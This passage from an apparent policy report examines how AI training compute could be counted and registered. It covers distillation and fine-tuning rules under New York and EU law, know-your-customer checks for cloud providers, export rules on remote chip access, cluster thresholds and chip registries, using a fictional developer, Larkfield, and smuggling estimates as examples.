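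CounselStack's copy of California's law has the same wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte drafted in July, copies it almost exactly and has no distillation clause. The bill replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as publishing its parameters. Publishing parameters uses no training compute, so the definition is little help in counting operations.

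### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is also presumed to be one, and the company must notify the Commission.

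According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify models become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The threshold for becoming a provider is relative because further training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission wanted to avoid penalising people who modify small models. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

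The rule is too lenient for large models. A third of Marwick's 2 × 10^26 FLOP is 6.7 × 10^25, so Larkfield could use 5 × 10^25, five times the level at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and stay below the indicator. R1's post-training took an estimated 20% of its total compute, or a quarter of the compute used before it. Another company that had done the same post-training on DeepSeek's published base model would have stayed under a third, despite the gain in reasoning.

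A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it has to use a fallback limit, which for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. For Marwick's model, this is a twentieth of the ordinary limit. At 5 × 10^24, Larkfield's modification would make Larkfield a provider if Marwick kept its compute figure secret, but not if Marwick published it. A public register of training compute would move many modifiers to the higher limit.

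Larkfield could also become a provider without training anything. If Marwick had clearly excluded the EU market and Larkfield built the model into a product for sale there, the Commission would treat Larkfield as the model's provider.

A developer can also merge several models, for example by averaging their parameters, with almost no compute of its own. The Commission counts the compute behind all the merged models. Erben and colleagues would count a shared original once and add the compute each developer used to specialise its version. Both approaches give about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a merger of two versions of Marwick's model, each fine-tuned with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the Commission treats merging as a small modification, the company that merged the models does not count as a provider under the one-third rule, and nobody has to report the total.

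### One student under each rule

Suppose Larkfield instead trains a new student model with 50 billion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher is Marwick's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, which has 500 billion active parameters.

If Larkfield buys a trillion tokens of saved answers, Marwick's chips use about 10^24 FLOP to generate them, at two operations per parameter per token. A trillion tokens is a generous assumption, since the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report would come to 160 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the answers if they aren't public, which gives a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues leave it out.

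If Marwick licenses its model to Larkfield, the teacher can instead supply live probabilities for all 16.7 trillion tokens. The teacher is ten times the student's size and performs two operations per parameter per token, while training the student takes six, so the teacher uses 10 × 2 ÷ 6, or 3.3, times as much compute as the student. The total is 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, and the Commission's general principle suggests the same. Neither includes the 2 × 10^26 operations Marwick used to train the teacher.

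The last column of the table shows what happens if Larkfield uses its 5 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune Marwick's published model. The table assumes that Larkfield passes New York's revenue test.

| Rule | New student, saved answers | New student, live probabilities | Marwick's model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, as signed in 2025 | A frontier model if compute cost over $5 million; no duties for Larkfield | Same | Status unclear; no duties for Larkfield |
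| New York now | 5 × 10^24; no filing | At most 2.2 × 10^25; no filing | Model at 2.05 × 10^26; probably no filing |
| European Commission | 6 × 10^24; no notice | 2.2 × 10^25; notice due | Notice due only if Marwick's compute is unknown |
| Erben and colleagues | 5 × 10^24; below the EU threshold | 2.2 × 10^25; above it | At least 2 × 10^26; who files is left open |

The $5 million floor would have been hard to apply. At Grok 4's rate, training the student would take about 2.5 million H100-hours, so it would have counted only if cloud prices averaged more than roughly $2 an hour. Because prices fall, a student of the same size could have counted one year and not the next.

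The distinction between live and saved outputs is also weak. Erben and colleagues count live teachers on the grounds that the teacher's probabilities depend on the model in training. This is true when the teacher responds to text that the student has just generated. For a fixed text, however, the probabilities are the same whichever student is trained on them, and a developer with enough storage could save them for several students. Erben and colleagues acknowledge in an annex that distillation needs its own rules.

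### Four remedies

A registry could count a teacher model's compute toward its student's total. Larkfield's student would then be listed at 2.05 × 10^26 and pass every threshold. But Larkfield would need Marwick's figure, and leading companies rarely publish theirs. The rule would also cover far too many models. If the Google model behind *s1* had passed 10^26, its students would have too, after 26 minutes of training. Chatbot text is now widespread on the web, so most new models are partly students of older ones. Erben and colleagues describe a dataset made with 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. They see no reliable way to convert a student's gain in ability into a share of its teachers' compute.

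These objections are much weaker when a developer copies another model's parameters. The developer knows which model it copied, and the new model starts with all the original's capabilities. A registry could therefore add the original's compute to any adapted version's total and require a filing only when the developer's own additional compute exceeded a threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP. This rule would put Larkfield's fine-tuned model on the register while exempting a hobbyist's.

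Lineage would be easier to collect. Each filing would name the models whose parameters the developer reused and the models that generated a substantial part of its training data. If researchers later found a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw in Marwick's model, officials could look up its descendants. The EU already requires some of this information, because a developer that becomes a provider by modifying a model must document its changes and any new training data. A company that broke a rival's terms of service to get its model's answers is unlikely to name the rival, but officials could still compare a false filing with the rival's account records. Lineage records would also miss any student model whose developer doesn't have to file, so the threshold for this short entry should be well below 10^25 operations.

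Capability tests would catch a student model whatever its origin. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Both a good student and a model trained with better methods would fit that description, so an unusual score justifies a question to the developer but doesn't prove distillation. In Europe, a high score could lead to designation, but the Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at the time, a standard that rises every year. A student that matches last year's best model may no longer qualify, even if its abilities are as dangerous as before. Duties after a designation based on capability also start only when the Commission informs the provider, and by then a published model may have spread widely.

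A law could place duties on the teacher model's provider, which can see the accounts, payments and pattern of requests, while the student's developer leaves few traces. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect coordinated requests, tightened checks on the kinds of account most open to abuse, and shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. The law could also require providers to report suspected large-scale extraction to the registrar, who would then know which companies to question about unregistered students.

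New York used to come closer to this. The act signed in 2025 counted unauthorised use of a frontier model as a reportable safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended list of incidents covers theft or alteration of a model's parameters only if someone is hurt, and extraction through ordinary questions isn't on the list. Millions of fraudulent exchanges might therefore go unreported.

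A duty on providers to report customers who appear to be collecting a model's answers to train their own would need safeguards. A company testing a model before buying it can send thousands of similar requests for innocent reasons, and some of the customers reported may be the provider's competitors. The registrar should keep reports confidential and treat them as a reason to ask questions. The duty wouldn't work for open models, because anyone with a copy can collect answers on their own hardware without the original developer knowing. To identify models trained on those answers, officials would have to rely on lineage filings and tests.

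## Checking who rents computing power

A lineage record or a compute estimate helps officials only if the developer files one. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, trains a model above the threshold on rented chips and declares nothing, the cloud company will still have a contract, invoices and a count of the hours Larkfield used. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would make cloud companies verify who their largest customers are and keep such records for the government. Banks have followed similar rules for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts them for companies that rent out AI chips.

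### What the cloud company would have to do

Egan and Heim would apply the scheme to customers who rent enough compute to train a leading model, which in 2023 meant one like GPT-4. Each customer would supply its registration documents, registered office, tax number and list of directors. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The cloud company would check these details against government registers and ask in general terms what the compute was for, including whether the customer planned to sublet any.

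Most of the checking would happen before the customer received any chips. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars, so they usually go through a sales team that already wants to know whether the customer can pay. For customers whose use grows gradually, the cloud company would add up chip-hours and issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

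The timing of the warnings depends on how the cloud company converts chip-hours into operations. Suppose Larkfield rents 23,000 H100s for 13 weeks and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a cloud company that assumed full speed would put the threshold at 28 million chip-hours. The warnings would come on days 25 and 41, and Larkfield would appear to cross the threshold on day 51, when it had done just over half the work. If the cloud company assumed 40% utilisation instead, the threshold would be 70 million chip-hours, and Larkfield would finish its run at 50 million without setting off the second warning. Counting at full speed is therefore safer, although it produces more false alarms.

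A threshold of 28 million chip-hours would flag many customers who hadn't done a training run that large, because a count of chip-hours doesn't show what the chips were doing. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much compute on a project as on the training run itself. A company using 1,000 H100s to answer customers' questions would also pass the threshold in a little over three years. The count therefore needs a time window. Nine months would be sensible, since Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs aren't economical, and it would limit the checks to customers averaging more than about 4,300 H100s over that period.

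A cloud company could also choose which customers to check by the size of the cluster they request. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That looks too high, because the usual hardware formula gives about 38,000 chips, and the rate Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4 gives 23,000. A cloud company that checked only customers requesting at least 60,000 chips would miss Larkfield.

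Egan and Heim would have the cloud company keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible markers include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models use. If Larkfield is a respectable domestic company with known investors, it matches none of these. The cloud company's records would prove that Larkfield had rented enough chips for the run, but the registrar would see them only after suspecting something and asking.

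Heim and colleagues suggest a check that would suit a registry better, in which a cloud company could refuse to provide that much compute until the customer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. Larkfield would then have to either file or lie to its supplier about what the chips were for. The registrar could also require a quarterly list of customers above the threshold and compare it with the register, which would catch a cloud company that had forgotten to ask for proof. The list would include businesses that don't train models, so the registrar would have to keep it confidential. Heim and colleagues would rather have cloud companies report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers better but leaves the decision to a company that wants to keep those customers.

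### What usage data shows

Cloud companies already collect most of the data such a rule would need. Heim and colleagues compared privacy policies and interviewed six providers, large and small.

| Data | Do cloud companies already hold it? | How far a customer could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, network addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
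| Electricity use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, and probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each machine's chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, and probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code, training data and model settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

The billing data is the most useful for a registry because the customer can't easily alter it. The cloud company produces it for its own purposes, and it gives an upper limit on the compute of any run. A registry could use it to check the hardware estimate in a developer's filing, which otherwise has no independent source.

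The information in the next two rows could help officials tell a training run from other work. In 2024, a frontier run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise types of work from these signals, and one group told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold up in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware.

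Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If a cloud company ran 200 large jobs a year, four of them training runs above the threshold, software that was wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag about ten jobs along with the four real cases. Heim and colleagues would therefore ask customers to declare what they are running, use the software to check the declarations, and follow up doubtful cases in person. The software would also need regular updates, since training methods change and some customers would try to disguise their work.

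A cloud company could answer most questions by reading a customer's code or data, but contracts generally forbid this unless the law requires it or the company needs access to keep the cluster running. Developers would be right to object, because their code and data are their main commercial secrets and the cloud company may be a competitor. Without that access, the company can't check which data a customer used or which safety tests it ran. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area in which a customer can run software and prove a chosen fact about it without revealing anything else. In 2024, nobody had fully tested this for regulatory checks. A registry of compute doesn't need it, because billing records are enough.

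### The American proposal of 2024

The proposed US know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order added a requirement to report foreign customers who used US clouds to train large models.

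The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency behind the draft rule on training runs, combined the two in a January 2024 proposal. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the government could have reviewed and approved these programmes and barred service to some customers. A company would also have had to report any deal with a foreigner that it knew could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not have protected itself by avoiding questions.

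The reporting duty covered only large models, but the identity checks applied to every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. A company can hardly know which customers are foreign without checking everyone. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president, criticised this approach in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, it objected that the checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the committee's report in its comments on the proposal.

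Heim and colleagues reply that checks limited to frontier-scale customers would affect few companies. This answers most of the complaint about burden but only part of the privacy objection, because customers abroad know that American authorities can demand data from cloud companies. In 2022, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The competitiveness objection is even harder to answer, because a foreign developer that dislikes the checks can rent elsewhere, and the government would then lose sight of its training run.

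The proposal is still pending but has made no visible progress. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules, lists no final version. A March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still finalize the identity-check requirement. The duty to report training runs, however, lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

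Even if the rule had been finished, it would have been of limited use to a registry because it didn't cover American customers. Americans would have reported their own training runs under the separate draft rule, and Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep records on them too, so that officials could check those reports. Requiring those records would probably take new legislation. The emergency powers behind the unfinished rule cover dealings with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act lets the government survey companies but gives it no clear way to check their answers.

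### What banks have learned

American banks must identify their customers and the people who own corporate customers, watch for unusual activity and report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, and that institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. The US figure is nearly 180 times the $229 million for FinCEN in the president's 2024 budget, so private companies bear almost all the cost.

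They give no figure for how much crime the rules stop, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze probably about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is a poor return on such spending, though the figure doesn't measure how many criminals the checks deter or how often bank records later help to convict someone.

A cloud KYC rule should work better than the banking version and cost less. Banks have to find suspicious payments among millions of ordinary ones, and criminals can move money in modest amounts. A frontier training run is much harder to hide because only a few dozen customers in the world could pay for one. But costs would rise quickly if a government applied the same checks to every customer, as the 2024 proposal would have done, or lowered the threshold to catch models adapted from others.

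Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led more customers to evade the rules by splitting payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting level, a practice that Congress made a crime. Developers might similarly split a training run among several accounts, and cloud companies would have to pool their records to notice. Competition law may restrict such sharing, so Egan and Heim want the US authorities to publish guidance on what it allows.

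### Developers who own their chips

A KYC rule applies when a developer rents from a separate cloud company, but many of the biggest runs take place on the developer's own hardware. Google and Meta train on chips they own, as xAI did with Grok 4. If Larkfield bought its 23,000 H100s, there would be no rental contract and no outside company recording how long it used them.

Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own compute provider, so it couldn't avoid the rule by calling the work internal. Larkfield's data centre staff would then have to keep the same records as a cloud company and report to the same authority. But they answer to the same chief executive as the people training the model, so their report would add little to Larkfield's own filing unless an outsider could inspect the records. If privately owned clusters had to be registered, officials would at least know which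 companies have the hardware for an undeclared run.

Close partnerships create a milder version of the same problem. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so each cloud company profits when its customer succeeds. Heim and colleagues warn that this gives both sides unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and eventually licences for the cloud companies. Records from a cloud company without a stake in its customer are better evidence, so a registrar short of staff should focus its inspections on companies that have one.

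### Resellers and shell companies

Larkfield could also rent through a reseller, a firm that leases chips in bulk and sublets them. The cloud company would verify the reseller, and Larkfield's name would appear only in the reseller's records. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by extending the identity checks to foreign resellers, and Egan and Heim would have cloud companies investigate, where relevant, who is subletting. The simplest rule for a registry would make the firm that rents directly to the developer responsible for the check, however many firms stand between it and the owner of the chips.

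A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, could hide who is renting the computing power. Egan and Heim hoped this would become harder in January 2024, when a new US rule would start requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so cloud companies can't rely on that register to check what a domestic customer tells them.

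Shell companies are a bigger problem for export controls than for a registry. An export official needs to know whether the customer is really Chinese, while a registrar mainly needs to know that somebody has rented enough chips for a frontier run and has not filed. An unknown company that spent $100 million on computing would stand out whoever owned it, and Egan and Heim already list unclear funding as a high-risk marker. The registrar could ask the shell company to file, and the cloud company could suspend its access until it did.

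### Renting American chips abroad

For years, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

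Chinese companies could rent controlled chips from data centres in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

Congress has not yet closed the gap. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, according to Tang, and senators have also made proposals. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. Voluntary reporting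 would help with customers a cloud company distrusts, but the company is unlikely to report a valued customer.

The Commerce Department acted first, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

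The limit is much lower than any threshold in the registry proposals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that work together as one. At the rate implied for Grok 4, that many chips would need about nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could therefore barely reach the EU's threshold in the longest run that makes economic sense, and would fall far short of 10^26.

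The rule is designed to control access, and it would give a registry only part of the information it needs. It doesn't require anyone to report a training run, and a French or American developer renting the same chips in Malaysia needs no licence. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so officials may have to work out from usage data whether a customer is really running one. The Commerce Department will still learn much from licence applications about who rents large clusters abroad, and could pass this information to a registrar. The details may change, since the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

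Stricter control may also reduce what officials can see. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds, partly because a cloud company can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after selling it. A ban would push Chinese developers towards their own chips or other countries' clouds, where American officials have no access to records. The new rule allows licences case by case, so the outcome depends on how many Commerce grants. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some advanced chips into China itself if the recipient uses strict KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. American officials will struggle to check how well a Chinese buyer does this.

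Other governments could run similar checks on their own cloud companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American cloud company with a customer in an allied country could report to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. They also raise the possibility of selling advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. That would give the United States strong influence over other countries while it controls the supply of the best chips, but it could drive buyers to other suppliers.

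### The gap in European law

The EU has the strictest duties for developers but no equivalent rule for cloud companies. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a general-purpose model's provider. A company that only rents out the chips is not the model's provider, and the act does not clearly require it to identify its customers or hand over their usage records. If Larkfield trained a model in a Frankfurt data centre, sold it in Europe and never notified the Commission, the Commission could question Larkfield but would have no clear power to make the cloud company answer.

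Data protection law is a further obstacle. Directors' home addresses and owners' dates of birth are personal data, and a company needs a legal ground to collect them. A legal obligation is one such ground, but it must come from EU or national law, so a cloud company in Europe could not rely on an American KYC rule. Sending the records to Washington would also be difficult. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States.

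New legislation could supply the missing legal power. The EU already requires data centre operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance, though not who their customers are. In the meantime, the Commission could ask every developer that notifies it of a model to name its cloud company and authorise that company to confirm the chip-hours. This would expose an understated compute figure. Finding a developer that never notified the Commission would still require a law that applied directly to cloud companies.

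## Tracking chips and registering clusters

If Larkfield, the fictional developer, owns the 23,000 H100s it needs for an undeclared run, no cloud company has a record of the run, but a hardware register would show officials the chips. Chips are also easier to find than a finished run. Training ends after a few months and leaves a file that fits on a portable drive, around a terabyte for the top open models according to Barnett, while the chips stay in their building for years, drawing power and needing repairs.

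Officials who knew about Larkfield's cluster could also work out how much training the company might have left undeclared. Its chips can complete about four runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so if Larkfield declared only one, about nine months of chip time would be unaccounted for. Larkfield might have used that time innocently, since companies also use their chips for experiments and for answering customers' queries.

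### The cluster rule in the 2023 order

President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on computing clusters as well as training runs. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The rule applied to clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The network condition separated clusters from stockpiles of chips, because chips that train one model together usually have to exchange results constantly.

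At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the threshold comes to about 101,000 chips. Running at full speed, they would reach the order's threshold for training runs in less than two weeks:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At the efficiency implied for Grok 4, the run would take about 20 days. Either way, the cluster threshold was much too high to back up the threshold for training runs. Larkfield can train a 10^26 model in 13 weeks on a cluster less than a quarter of the reportable size, so if it had hidden the run, the cluster rule would not have alerted officials. To include every cluster that could reach 10^26 within the economic limit of nine months, the threshold would have to be about 4,300 H100s.

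The high threshold also weakened another part of the order. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models, but the interim definition covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company that rented 23,000 H100s for 13 weeks would have met the first condition but not the second.

The Commerce Department's draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) raised the network condition from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre. Two buildings with a fast enough link would therefore have counted as one cluster. The draft also specified speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher figures manufacturers quote for chips that skip multiplications by zero. But neither the draft nor the earlier definition specified a number format. An H100 is twice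 as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and at the 8-bit speed about 51,000 of them would have met the threshold.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above either threshold. Only companies that had notified the department at least once had to confirm each quarter that they had nothing to report, and they could stop after seven such quarters. The confirmations could have exposed a company that stopped reporting, but not one that had never reported.

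### A threshold of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett works, proposes a far lower threshold in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would cover any set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Governments would register these clusters and move them into monitored facilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and would require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP.

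The cluster threshold follows from the ban. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 989 trillion FLOP per second) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

MIRI's commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which gives the same answer. The draft also avoids the ambiguity in the American rule by defining an H100-equivalent in terms of total processing performance, the measure in the US licence rule on remote access. That measure already accounts for the length of the numbers, so switching to shorter ones doesn't change the count.

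Registering clusters does much less to support the limit on post-training. The same 16 chips, which nobody has to register, would reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins in about a week, and 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s to train a capable reasoning model in 26 minutes.

This table compares four cluster sizes. The times are for chips running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, so a real run would take nearly twice as long even at Grok 4's efficiency. The power figures are scaled down from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training run.

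| H100s | Where the size comes from | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's draft treaty | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 20 kW |
| 760 | US licence limit for Chinese companies' remote access | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 1 MW |
| 4,300 | Smallest cluster able to reach 10^26 in nine months | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9 months | 5 MW |
| 101,000 | US executive order of 2023 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 130 MW |

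MIRI says its thresholds exclude most household and personal use, since an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. They would still cover most university AI departments and many small companies, because 17 H100s fit in three ordinary servers. Governments that wanted to halt AI progress might accept that burden. For a registry that only records runs above 10^26, a threshold of 4,300 H100s would work as well with far fewer entries, provided that developers can't combine several smaller sites.

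### A record for every chip

A cluster register relies on owners to declare their clusters, whereas a chip registry records who holds each AI chip, starting with the manufacturer. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who study chip smuggling, proposed a chip registry in 2023.

In the simplest version, Nvidia would record each chip's serial number in a new entry when it shipped the chip. Chips often change hands several times after that. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The seller and the buyer would both file the serial number at each sale, so both would have to lie to create a false entry. The owner would update the address whenever the chip moved. A recycler would have to confirm that it had destroyed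 the chip before the owner could close the entry. Otherwise, the easiest way to explain a missing chip would be to claim it had been scrapped.

Adding up the entries would show who held enough chips for a large run. Larkfield's 23,000 H100s would be in the registry even if Larkfield had not declared a cluster or had split the purchase across many orders.

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites press reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. Journalists brought the gap to light, but comparing purchases with addresses in a registry would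 have revealed it too.

Chips already sold are the main difficulty. Barnett considers new production far easier to track than chips that have already spread around the world, because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A registry that began with new chips could still cover most computing power fairly soon. Kumar and Manning expect the compute available for AI to grow fourfold a year. If the stock of chips grew at that rate, those added since the registry opened would make up three-quarters of it after one year and about 94% after two. But the older chips would still exist, and Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters. Larkfield needs only 23,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025.

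Governments may also leave their own chips unregistered. Barnett expects some to be unwilling to declare chips in military data centres, and says a state anticipating a ban might stockpile chips.

### How many chips have gone missing

Smuggling shows how poorly governments track chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

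Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

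The main weakness in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power is its assumption about how much smuggling is detected. It assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because detection rates are 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the known allegations, so the estimated total would fall considerably if either allegation proved wrong.

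Epoch AI compares its result with earlier estimates by CNAS and by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology. CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) states its 2024 range less precisely, as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
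| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its count of dealers. Customs data are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

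Prosecutors have brought chip-smuggling cases of very different sizes. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment alleges that Super Micro staff sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, and it traces $510 million worth of them to China in April and May 2025. In a smaller case, Hao Global sent 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, probably reached China. In Florida, prosecutors alleged that two men had set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front. Fortune (2026) reports that the scheme shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025.

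The size of these shipments matters for a registry. The Florida chips would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so missing them would do little harm to a register of frontier runs, although they are far above MIRI's threshold. Hao Global's chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two months at full speed. The 660,000 chips in total would be enough for about 29 clusters of Larkfield's size, if they had been gathered in one place.

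According to the Super Micro indictment, the front company had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. If large buyers had been required to register where their chips would operate, an official could have asked the company for the address of its data centre before the second shipment.

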